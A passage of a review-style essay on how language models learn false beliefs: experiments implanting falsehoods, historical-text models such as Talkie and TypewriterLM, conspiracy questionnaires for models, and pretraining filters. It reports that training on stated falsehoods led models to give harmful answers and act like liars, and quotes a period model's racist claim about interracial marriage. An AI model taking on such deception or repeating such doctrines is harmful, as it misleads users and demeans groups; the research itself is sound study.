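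The coherent story produced more belief, as measured by a truth probe, but less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained on the ordered answers, those that still represented the true outcome most strongly gave the most harmful answers to unrelated questions (*r* = .96). Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between what a model represents and what it states causes the misalignment. A plausible reason is that the model learns to act like a liar and generalises from that character.

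If this is right, a well-integrated false belief may be harder to notice than a superficial one. A model that had learned a coherent medical myth could remain polite and helpful while giving bad medical advice. The same explanation could mean that the food-safety pseudoscience spread so widely partly because GPT-4.1 had already learned the correct information, though Graham and colleagues did not test this. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, so the pattern may differ for documents like those in the cake experiment.

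### Beliefs that keep a model from answering

The CART also counts dysfunctional beliefs about oneself as contaminated mindware. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a belief affects a model's thinking. The researchers trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

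The researchers then gave each model a questionnaire that offered six replies to each question, one for each belief. It covered matters absent from the training, including what the model noticed in a situation and how it explained events. On these questions, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 17 percent to between 31 and 41 percent. A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies explained only part of this increase.

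The belief also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable replied "I don't know" three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief, even to factual questions they had been able to answer. The trained models gave harmful answers to at most 0.1 percent of the usual test questions for emergent misalignment, so this was not emergent misalignment. Presenting the same sentences as another person's thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet, reduced the spread of the belief by at most half.

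## What language models have been found to believe

Experiments that implant a falsehood show what a model can learn from concentrated training, but not what models have picked up from ordinary text. This is hard to establish with a web corpus, which is too large to inspect and contains both false claims and rebuttals of them. It should be easier with a corpus of old books, since historians know many of the errors in it and most of the later rebuttals are missing. Several groups have now trained models only on such text.

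### Models trained only on old text

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, about 98 percent of them from books in Harvard's library. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of London criminal trials. Old text is scarce compared with the web, so training went through the corpus about 2.6 times.

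Post-training on modern worked examples would have taught the model modern views. Luo and colleagues therefore required every word of an example answer to come from a passage in an old source, apart from a short list of words such as "the".

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion weights. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases as well as books. Its developers fine-tuned it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers during preference tuning, which they admit made Talkie less true to its period. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

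### Knowledge from after the cutoff

These models are useful only if later knowledge has not leaked into them. Luo and colleagues measured leakage in two ways, using events from Wikipedia's timelines. The first was how improbable a model finds the description of an event. They added up the usual −log *p* penalty over the tokens of the description and converted it to bits per byte:

bits per byte = total penalty / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

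TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to 1913 and 1.60 on descriptions of later ones. At those averages, a 100-letter description of a later event is 36 bits, or about 70 billion times, less probable to the model than one of an earlier event. A modern Llama model showed no such rise over the centuries.

For the second measure, recall, the researchers asked each model about 1,744 events and when they happened. The chat version of Talkie gave the right year and some correct new detail for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff and almost none after it. The better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 percent before its cutoff and 0.1 percent after. When answers needed only a correct detail, not the year, the figures for later events rose to 0.9 percent for Talkie and 0.6 percent for TypewriterLM.

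TypewriterLM's low leakage is only mildly reassuring, because a model that can't recall most events in its corpus would also fail to recall most of what had leaked in. Talkie's developers report that it can recall some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to the journal of the House of Representatives, which the library catalogue dates to 1789, the year the series began.

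They add that later social values may also have leaked into the training data, and that these are much harder to detect than knowledge of later events. A model that condemns child labour could have learned to do so from a reformer writing in 1905 or from a 1960 book included by mistake.

### The doctrines these models repeat

Researchers have published very little on which medical, racial or scientific doctrines these models repeat. Both teams warn that their models can produce offensive text, but neither tested for particular doctrines.

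*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two models continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one produced the stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, while the larger one imitated a demographic study. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. A prompt can therefore elicit the prejudice, but this prompt was a leading one, and a single sample isn't enough to tell how often the prejudice would appear.

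The fullest evidence on Talkie concerns moral views. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences on 12 contested subjects, such as contraception and married women's paid work. They drew 25 completions per sentence and generally kept one that expressed the model's most common position. The two models' positions were opposed on 10 of the 12 subjects. Talkie's completions described spanking a child as justifiable and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

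Most of these are moral verdicts, which evidence alone can't refute, but the reason Talkie gave against interracial marriage is a factual claim and a racial doctrine. It is unclear how much modern post-training affected the verdicts, because the paper describes the model as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another.

The verdicts also don't show what people believed in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared eight of them with the earliest Gallup polls on the same questions, from 1936 to 1969, and the majority of respondents agreed with Talkie on five. Coin flips would match the majority on at least five questions 36 percent of the time. The polls came after Talkie's period, and the people who wrote and published books were never a cross-section of the public. The historian Benjamin Breen reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic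 field?* that he asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves. They overwhelmingly described themselves as male, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "Gentleman".

Breen also asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. In one answer the president was James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him, and in another it was Herbert Hoover. If a belief is a stable pattern in what a model says, infers and does, Talkie has no belief about the date. But it seems to have picked up some of the period's ways of reasoning. When Breen asked about the distant future, it wrote about Heaven and the end of the world, whereas a modern writer might discuss technology or the climate.

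This spread of dates also matters for scientific doctrines. Most of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from the nineteenth century, and for much of that century doctors blamed cholera on bad air. By 1913, the model's cutoff, they knew that a bacterium causes it. A model that follows the frequencies in its corpus could still favour the bad-air theory, because that theory appeared in books for more decades.

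This would not be difficult to test. For its own experiments, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* specifies 120 false statements that Charles Darwin would have accepted in about 1882, such as the bad-air theory of disease. Someone could compare the probabilities Talkie assigns to each statement and its modern correction, then repeat the test on its twin, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers for download for such comparisons. Since the two models share a design and a training budget, most of the difference would come from their training text.

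### Inherited errors and invented ones

Some false answers from a historical model don't reflect the beliefs of its time. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define some words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It defined a coach as a covered vehicle drawn by two horses, an old sense of the word inherited from the corpus. It defined a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive", which was almost certainly never a common belief. This definition looks like an invention that combines words from books about railways.

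Inherited misconceptions and invented claims need different remedies. Removing false text from a corpus can remove an inherited misconception, but it won't stop a model from making things up, and may make that more likely if it leaves the model without information on the subject. The larger Polish model made both kinds of error. It inherited a hostile way of writing about Jews and added invented figures, putting the number of foreign Jews at 700,000 and then, three lines away, giving 82,000 for the whole province.

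Repeated sampling can help show which of a model's statements reflect patterns in its training corpus. When Yakura and colleagues drew 25 completions for each sentence, Talkie's verdicts were consistent enough to have a most common answer, but its reasons almost never repeated. The verdict on interracial marriage therefore probably reflects a pattern in the corpus, while the reason it gave, about harmony, may be just one of many it could have produced. Repetition doesn't prove that a claim came from the corpus, since a model can also make the same mistake every time. If the corpus is open, researchers can also search it for the claim, as Luo and colleagues did with their leaks.

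A third possibility is ignorance, which Stanovich would call a mindware gap. TypewriterLM's base model answered 43 percent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a small modern model answered 77 percent correctly. If TypewriterLM's base model gave the wrong cause for a disease, researchers would first have to rule out guessing.

### A conspiracy questionnaire for four models

In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Francesco Corso and colleagues tested whether current models have a general conspiratorial outlook. They combined four questionnaires designed for people, including the 75 statements from which Brotherton and colleagues made their scale, and removed duplicates, leaving 126. They sorted these into five themes: nothing is a coincidence, secret powers control events, science deserves mistrust, the truth is hidden from the public, and aliens visit the Earth.

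Four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights rated the statements one at a time, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and then explained each score. The models were Gemma 3, Qwen3, Mistral Small and a version of Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed.

Average agreement was 3.8 for hidden truth, 3.4 for no coincidences and 2.2 for UFOs. The scores for secret powers and mistrust of science were neutral or lower. Qwen3 agreed least, with scores up to 50 percent lower than the other models' scores. The Gemma model without safeguards agreed more strongly than the rest. This could mean that post-training hides a tendency towards conspiracy beliefs learned in pretraining. But removing a model's tendency to refuse might also make it more likely to agree with whatever it reads, and scores on conspiracy statements alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

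The researchers compared the models with people who had answered the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, after converting the human scores to the same scale.

| Statement, shortened | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many important things | 4.10 | 3.9 |
| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 4.05 | 3.9 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence politics | 3.62 | 3.0 |
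| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities | 2.88 | 3.8 |

In the table, the models answer much like people, except that they agree more that there are hidden connections. The comparison is only a loose one, though. Each model answered each statement once, and four whole-number answers can average 3.75 or 4, but not 3.9, so the models' figures appear to be averages over groups of up to 47 statements, while the human figures are for single statements. The 3.8 in the last row is also hard to reconcile with the 3.4 that the paper gives for the same group elsewhere.

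### Whether the scores show belief

The instruction that Corso and colleagues gave the models began "Predict an answer to the given survey items" and did not ask whether the statements were true. A model that rejects every conspiracy theory could still predict, correctly, that most people think politicians hide their motives. If the models were predicting people's answers, the 3.9 for that statement is a fairly good estimate of the human score of 4.05 and doesn't show the model's own view. This reading fits the coincidence statements less well, because people on average disagreed with the one in the table.

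Models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Corso and colleagues included statements from a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, and the models moderately agreed with those too. This is only weak evidence of such a tendency, because anyone who reasons well should agree that people ought to consider evidence against their beliefs. The low score for UFOs also shows that the models did not agree with everything. A better check would reverse some statements, for example to "politicians usually tell the public their true motives." If a model agreed with both versions, that would show a habit of agreeing rather than suspicion of politicians.

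The third difficulty is that the score depends on how plausible the statements are, a problem Imhoff and Bertlich raised about questionnaires for people. A well-informed person might well rate the hidden-truth statements near 4 on average and the UFO statements near 2, which is roughly what the models did.

A model with accurate views about both politics and the public could have produced most of these scores, though that doesn't prove that the models lack a conspiratorial outlook.

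### Personas and conspiratorial prompts

Capable models can write convincingly from a point of view they have merely been given. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this with *Chronologic*, a benchmark of 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. A typical question asks what a particular kind of writer would have said, such as a nationalist historian in India in 1922. One test compared the probabilities each model gave to authentic and false answers. On fill-in-the-gap questions, Talkie's base model rated the authentic text most probable 39.5 percent of the time and its modern twin 18.2 percent, so Talkie's probabilities follow the writing of the period more closely.

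The order reversed when the models wrote their own answers. On questions that asked for a longer passage or a line of dialogue, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 out of 100 and the chat version of Talkie scored 32.9. Even the best models exaggerated the period, with too many thees and thous and women who were too pious. GPT-6 Astra's ability to imitate a Victorian well doesn't show that it holds Victorian beliefs.

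The same caution applies to the later experiments by Corso and colleagues. They gave the models descriptions of 160 people, based on real survey participants, and asked how each person would answer. The scores moved towards the neutral 3, as one would expect from sensible guesses about strangers. Where the models had rejected a theory, they now rejected it less firmly, so adding a persona raised agreement with conspiracies on average.

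The differences between the personas were small, but the models predicted more conspiracy belief for people who were non-white, older, poorer or Republican. Surveys partly support this profile, but they link conspiracy belief to youth or find no effect of age. The models' explanations for their predictions also relied on stereotypes, citing retirement and experience for older people and critical thinking for the young. These results are better evidence of what the models have learned about groups of people than of whether the models accept the theories.

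In the last experiment, the researchers listed some of the conspiracy statements as a person's beliefs and asked the models how that person would answer others. Average agreement rose above 4.5 in all five groups, while answers to the unrelated control statements hardly changed. Openly racist requests often trigger refusals, but these prompts did not. Corso and colleagues accept that a model that adopts beliefs on request is simply following instructions, but they worry that a propagandist could use this. Models' success at arguing for conspiracies when told to suggests that this concern is justified.

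The predictions were also too extreme. In Rizeq's students, paranormal, conspiracy and antiscience beliefs correlated at around .4, so someone two standard deviations above average on one kind of belief should be only about 0.8 above average on another. The statements Corso and colleagues used are mostly about conspiracies and are probably more strongly correlated than that, but near-maximum agreement with all of them is still exaggerated. The models also predicted that conspiracy believers would be slightly more open-minded than average, but believers score below average for open-mindedness on questionnaires.

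### Stronger and newer models

Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Mistral Small are medium-sized models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The signs are encouraging for common misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* gives its finding in its title, and the most capable models now often score highest on TruthfulQA, although that test has faults.

The evidence on whether language models believe conspiracy theories is mostly indirect. In the persuasion experiments of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, most of the models argued effectively for either side. They can't have believed both, so the arguments they will write don't show what they would say if simply asked.

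Even plain questions may not reveal what a model believes, because newer models often decline to take a side. When Yakura and colleagues first asked GPT-5.5 for its moral verdicts, 94 of 300 answers only commented on the question, so they had to restrict it to two possible verdicts. A model that avoided a question about a conspiracy theory in the same way would be scored as truthful on many tests, but its answer wouldn't show whether it would rely on the theory in other work.

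These results also don't show how often the strongest models repeat false health claims in everyday use, or whether they do so more in some languages than in others. Language could matter because a false cure that English-speaking doctors have often debunked may have few critics in a language with less text online. Corso and colleagues took their questionnaires mainly from Western research, and the prompts they published are in English. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a patient asking in Amharic would get accurate answers.

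### General suspicion without particular theories

Some people give up a particular conspiracy theory but remain just as suspicious in general. The four models' scores look similar, in that the models rejected claims about UFOs but accepted claims about hidden truth. Corso and colleagues suggest that developers focus on well-known theories in training data and post-training, and that a general outlook is harder to target. This is plausible, since it is easier to list false theories than every way of being too suspicious.

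The evidence so far only suggests this pattern in models. The statements about hidden truth are more plausible than those about aliens, which could explain the gap without any general suspicion. The study also tested no base models, so it can't show that post-training removed the particular beliefs but left the general suspicion in place. Giving the same statements to an open model such as Olmo 3 before and after post-training would test that. If post-training did have this effect, agreement with the statements about aliens should fall sharply, while agreement with those about hidden truth should barely change.

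To test for the suspicion itself, researchers would need events that no corpus mentions. They could invent events, vary the evidence for a conspiracy as Frenken and colleagues did, and ask the model directly which explanation is most likely to be true. A model with a conspiratorial outlook would keep choosing the conspiracy even when the evidence no longer supported it, while one that had only learned that governments keep secrets would change its answer.

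## Removing such text before training

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a false doctrine is to remove the text that teaches it. Ordinary quality filters remove only some of this text, and only by accident, because they select mainly for style. A developer who wants to remove pseudoscience needs a filter built for that purpose.

### How a purpose-built filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented filter of this kind. The team, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to remove one narrow scientific subject from a web corpus.

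Their filter begins with a keyword screen, which takes little computation. A language model read about 15,000 papers on the subject and listed technical terms that rarely appear in general text, and 6,178 keywords remained after checking. A program then searched every document for these keywords. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few to be flagged and went straight into the training data. On test documents, the screen flagged 98 percent of those on the subject, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were on the subject.

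A classifier therefore estimates the probability that each flagged document is on the subject. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 examples, two-thirds of them on other subjects. Their best examples of the subject were all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the subject in other kinds of text.

The developer must also choose a threshold, the probability above which the filter removes a document. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2 percent of the documents from the smaller, later stage of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, and mostly used a threshold of 0.0105, which removed 5 percent.

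The last step is to replace the text the filter removed, since otherwise the model trains on less text and perhaps on less science. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to restore the total. In the later stage, they also added documents that the screen had flagged but the classifier had approved. A pseudoscience filter could similarly replace a page promoting a false cure with an accurate page about the same illness.

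### Why most of the removed pages may be harmless

If 1 percent of web pages promote pseudoscience, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, only about 15 percent of the pages it removes will be pseudoscience. Out of 10,000 pages, it would remove 90 of the 100 that promote pseudoscience and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, for a total of 585.

In general, if a share *b* of pages is pseudoscience, and the filter removes a share *c* of those pages and a share *f* of all others, then the share of removed pages that are pseudoscience is

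*bc* / [*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

For half of the removed pages to be pseudoscience in this example, *f* would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

A keyword screen helps because most harmless pages never reach the classifier. Suppose the screen flags 800 of the 10,000 pages, including 98 of the 100 pseudoscience pages. The last row of the table reflects that pages containing the keywords are harder to judge.

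| Filter | Pseudoscience removed | Other pages removed | Pseudoscience as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads every page | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Keyword screen first, classifier wrongly flags 5% | 88 | 35 | 72% |
| Keyword screen first, classifier wrongly flags 30% | 88 | 211 | 29% |

Published test scores can hide this problem, because the test sets contain a much higher proportion of conspiracy theories than the web does. PsyCoMark's *Dataset Description*, which presents the Reddit posts for a 2026 competition on detecting conspiracy theories, lists 630 trial labels of "conspiracy" and 655 of "not conspiracy". On such an even mixture, about 95 percent of the imaginary classifier's flags would be correct. Real classifiers do worse. On slightly different measures, where 1 is perfect, *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026) reports that an ordinary classifier scored 0.77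 in the competition. Spanakis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, report 0.79 for a system in which several language models generate arguments about each post before another classifies it.

### Rebuttals, history and fiction

The false alarms will fall disproportionately on articles that debunk false claims. An article debunking a false cure has to name the cure and describe its supposed effects, so it shares many distinctive words with the pages it refutes. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, examined documents in Dolma, an open training corpus, that mention vaccines and microchips close together. Among those that took a side, only 4 percent supported the claim that vaccines contain microchips. A filter that removed all these documents would remove 24 rebuttals for every page that promoted the claim.

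Historians and novelists also write about secret plots without asking anyone to believe in them. Fiction may be the hardest case, because a thriller may never make it clear that its secret society doesn't exist, whereas a history of the witch trials usually makes it clear that the accused were innocent.

Philosophers distinguish using words to assert something from mentioning them to discuss them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers can tell misinformation from replies that refute it. An older fake-news classifier caught 95 percent of the misinformation but also flagged 98 percent of the rebuttals. GPT-4 caught 92 percent of the misinformation and flagged 10 percent of the rebuttals. Spanakis and colleagues describe a similar mistake, the "Reporter Trap", in which models penalise neutral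 reporting about conspiracies.

These errors can make a corpus worse. Suppose it contains 100 pages that promote a claim and 200 that refute it. A filter with the older classifier's error rates would leave about five promoting pages and four rebuttals, so the promoting share would rise from 33 to 55 percent. With GPT-4's error rates, it would leave about eight promoting pages and 180 rebuttals, and the share would fall to 4 percent. Newer models can probably do better, though running a large model on billions of pages is expensive.

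Researchers can also train a classifier to detect whether a text endorses a theory. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) used a separate classifier for each of 16 theories about COVID-19, and counted a tweet only if the classifier gave at least an 80 percent probability that it endorsed the theory. This should keep many rebuttals from being removed, but someone has to label examples for every theory, so text endorsing a new one would get through.

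Blocking whole sites or forums would not avoid the problem. In *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale*, Diab, Nefriana and Lin (2024) used a classifier to estimate that only a third of the posts in Reddit's most active conspiracy forums promoted a conspiracy theory. Some of the others tried to debunk one.

### What filtering out a subject achieved

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter used only the keyword screen and removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Building and running the version that also used the classifier took 0.83 percent as much computation as training a model.

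The researchers tested knowledge of the removed subject with multiple-choice questions. When a model rated each answer without seeing the others, the strong filter lowered accuracy from 36 to 24 percent, about what guessing would give. When the model saw all four answers together, accuracy fell only from 43 to 35 percent, perhaps because it could still rule out unlikely answers. The average score on four general tests hardly changed, from 56.1 percent to 55.5 percent with the strong filter and 57.4 percent with the two-stage one.

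The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject when the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. But the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt. Filtering therefore gives no protection against pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web.

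In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false text about the subject, hoping to strengthen the models' ignorance. The false text brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that rewriting documents one at a time failed to produce a coherent false belief. This is plausible, since Slocum and colleagues found that false documents work much better when they are consistent with one another.

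This filter had a different aim from the one most developers would have for conspiracy theories. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew nothing about the subject, so losing accurate text about it did no harm. A chatbot meant to answer conspiracy believers needs accurate text about the theories.

### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Other teams had removed toxic or otherwise harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving. To explain the different results, O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering can suppress knowledge but not propensities, which are general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to help with harmful requests. They suggest that precise knowledge, such as a scientific procedure, comes from a small number of documents and can't be worked out by a model not trained on those documents, whereas a propensity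 doesn't depend on particular facts.

The conjecture is probably wrong when stated that strongly. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that developers may have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that is better at recognising it. Later fine-tuning reduced the effects of such choices but did not eliminate them. *Alignment Pretraining* used a keyword list to remove discussion of AI from a corpus, and the rate of misaligned behaviour on one set of questions fell from 40 to 22 percent. Filtering can evidently weaken a propensity, even if it doesn't remove it. Adding examples of AI systems behaving well reduced misaligned behaviour much more.

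A conspiracy theory contains both precise knowledge and ideas that a model could invent. The supposed evidence is precise knowledge, since a model is unlikely to come up with the standard arguments about shadows in the Apollo photographs unless it has read them. The plot is much easier to invent, since a model only needs to know about governments, rockets and film studios. In the bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu's models kept producing the story of arson arrests even when they no longer reproduced the false number. A filter might similarly remove a theory's details but leave a model able to reconstruct the plot. If the conjecture is roughly right, filtering should work best on doctrines with arbitrary details, such as the traits that astrologers assign to the twelve signs.

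A conspiratorial style is much closer to a propensity. In *ConspirED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) labelled articles for six traits, including extreme suspicion of official accounts, treating chance events as deliberate, and counting contrary evidence as part of the plot. None of these requires a particular theory or set of keywords, and the researchers note that mainstream politicians argue in similar ways. They also asked six models to make misleading passages sound like journalism. The models resisted misinformation from a fact-checking collection more often than they resisted passages in a conspiratorial style. This fits the suggestion in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* that developers target specific beliefs and find the general outlook harder to reach. Removing every page about the moon hoax, chemtrails and secret world government would still leave much text from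 which a model could learn to treat chance events as deliberate.

### The missing experiment and its substitutes

No published experiment seems to have removed conspiracy theories or pseudoscience from a pretraining corpus and tested whether the model's output still reflected them. Researchers could train one model with the pages that promote these beliefs removed and another with an equal number of random pages on the same topics removed, then compare the models' answers, advice and explanations of invented events. This need not be extremely expensive, since O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000.

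Jia and colleagues provide the closest substitute. For 12 disputed medical claims, they estimated how many documents in three open corpora supported each claim and how many opposed it, then asked models trained on those corpora about the claims. The two claims with the most one-sided support were that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer and that magnet therapy helps arthritis. In Dolma, one of the corpora, 61 and 66 percent of the documents that took a side supported them. None of the three models denied either claim.

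The share of documents supporting a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number did. Dolma contains about 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism but only about 330 that support magnet therapy. The finding fits the idea that models learn the relative frequency of competing claims, and it suggests that a filter should change that balance. But it is only a correlation across 12 claims that also differ in other ways. For example, magnet therapy sounds less dangerous than most of the others, which might make models less careful about it.

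General-purpose models also supported a claim more often when the question assumed it was true. They supported it in 31 percent of their answers when asked how the supposed effect worked, compared with 10 percent when asked whether there was any evidence for it. A model that had never read a rebuttal might be even more likely to accept the premise of such a question, so a filter that removed both the claims and their rebuttals could make this problem worse.

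Some developers now include accuracy in their quality filters. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model grade 500,000 documents on six criteria, one of which was factual reliability and the use of credible sources. They then trained a classifier to predict the grades from only the first 512 tokens of each page, so it could penalise an article that opens with a myth and refutes it later. Because accuracy was only one part of a single overall grade, comparisons of writing quality and benchmark scores can't isolate its effect.

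*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a filter that selects "factual" documents. The developers trained a small classifier and one 16 times as large. The two had similar test scores, but the small one rejected documents that improved the model's benchmark results when the developers put them back. Running the large one on the whole corpus would have taken over 200,000 hours of processor time, so they put faster filters in front of it, which kept about 95 percent of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computation. A document that helps a model answer factual questions can still contain false claims, so this is not a test of removing pseudoscience either.

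### Who decides what counts as contaminated

Every filter depends on someone's judgment of which texts are contaminated, and people often disagree. In the PsyCoMark trial data, 22 percent of the labels were "can't tell". In *Conspiracy Frame* (Campana Piva, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026), students labeled messages from conspiratorial groups on Telegram, a messaging app. They called only 21 percent conspiratorial, and their agreement averaged 0.41 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two people each call a fifth of the messages conspiratorial, a kappa of 0.41 means that only about 53 percent of the messages one person picks are also picked by the other. On messages from new channels, kappa fell to 0.23.

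Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Some psychologists count only false theories as conspiracy theories, which excludes Watergate. Diab and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as any accusation, true or false, that someone is secretly working towards a malevolent goal. A filter built on their definition could remove early reporting on Watergate, while one built on the narrower definition would have to separate false accusations from true ones.

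That can change over time. Bates and colleagues mention surveillance by the US National Security Agency as another theory that proved accurate. One category they used to select recent conspiracy articles was the idea that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, which some scientists and intelligence agencies consider possible. The articles came from a website known for conspiracy theories and may well have been badly argued. But a classifier trained on such examples could learn to treat the subject itself as a sign of contamination, and a model trained on the filtered corpus would still reflect that judgment after the evidence had changed.

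Political disputes raise a similar problem. Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024*, treat distinguishing critical texts from conspiratorial ones as a separate task. An article that accuses a drug company of hiding side effects could be either. Stanovich and Toplak showed that the choice of test items can make one political side look more gullible than the other. A filter based on an unbalanced list of conspiracy theories would also remove more of that side's writing, including some legitimate criticism.

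Filtering could remove more text by minority groups than by others. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering, and cite a 2021 paper by Albert Xu and colleagues, "Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices". If most of the examples in a dialect are labelled "conspiracy", a classifier can learn to treat the dialect itself as evidence of conspiracy. Some groups also have good reasons to distrust officials. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. A filter that penalised distrust of health officials might remove accounts of the study by the people it affected.

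Developers increasingly leave the labelling to another language model, as in *Gaperon* and AliceAI. This makes it affordable to label hundreds of thousands of documents, but the older model's mistakes then affect what goes into the new model's corpus. Publishing the labelling instructions and a sample of the removed pages would at least let outsiders check for such mistakes.

### The case for filtering

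A developer can remove pages that tell people with diabetes to stop taking insulin without having to define conspiracy theories. The filter could remove only pages that clearly endorse specific, dangerous claims that researchers refuted long ago. Contested politics and new allegations would stay in the corpus. The removed pages would stay online, where anyone could still read them or show them to a model.

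False alarms matter less than the 15 percent figure suggests. The Olmo developers discarded about 99 percent of the web documents they started with, mostly for reasons unrelated to truth. Wrongly discarding another 5 percent is a small loss by comparison, as long as those pages are not mainly rebuttals.

Filtering may be especially useful for claims that few people have bothered to refute. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training won't weaken a consistent falsehood merely because it is false, so its share of the text matters. For magnet therapy, Jia and colleagues' figures imply about 330 supporting documents in Dolma and 170 opposing ones. A filter that removed 90 percent of the supporting documents and 10 percent of the opposing ones would lower the supporting share from 66 to 18 percent. That would mean removing only about 300 supporting documents from a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens.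 If O'Brien and colleagues' results carry over, the effect of filtering should also survive later training better than a correction added afterwards.

This argument is weaker for the moon landings, where plenty of rebuttals already exist. It is strongest for obscure cures and for languages with little text online, but filters may also be least reliable in those cases. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect this is why it made mistakes such as removing a set of French translation exercises that included a passage about drought monitoring.

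## Keeping such text and marking it

A filter that removes everything about chakras also removes information a chatbot needs to answer a user with diabetes who writes that blocked chakras cause the disease. Text by critics could supply much of that information, but it may leave out how believers reply to objections. A model also trained on believers' writing should be better at answering them. This is the main argument for keeping contaminated text in the corpus, although the best evidence for it comes from an experiment on insults and hate speech, not false beliefs.

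### Models trained on toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether text that makes a base model worse can make it easier to correct later. They trained Olmo models with about a billion weights on C4, which contains little toxic text, and added posts from the forum 4chan. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points.

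As the share of 4chan text rose, the models became better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. The researchers also trained probes to detect toxicity from each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. On average, the probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model with 25 percent 4chan text than in the one with none. The average gain was small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and developers can use those heads to correct the model.

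One way to do so is steering, which shifts the output of chosen attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. A classifier then rated the toxicity of the models' replies to two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model.

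| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity, first set | Toxicity, second set | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
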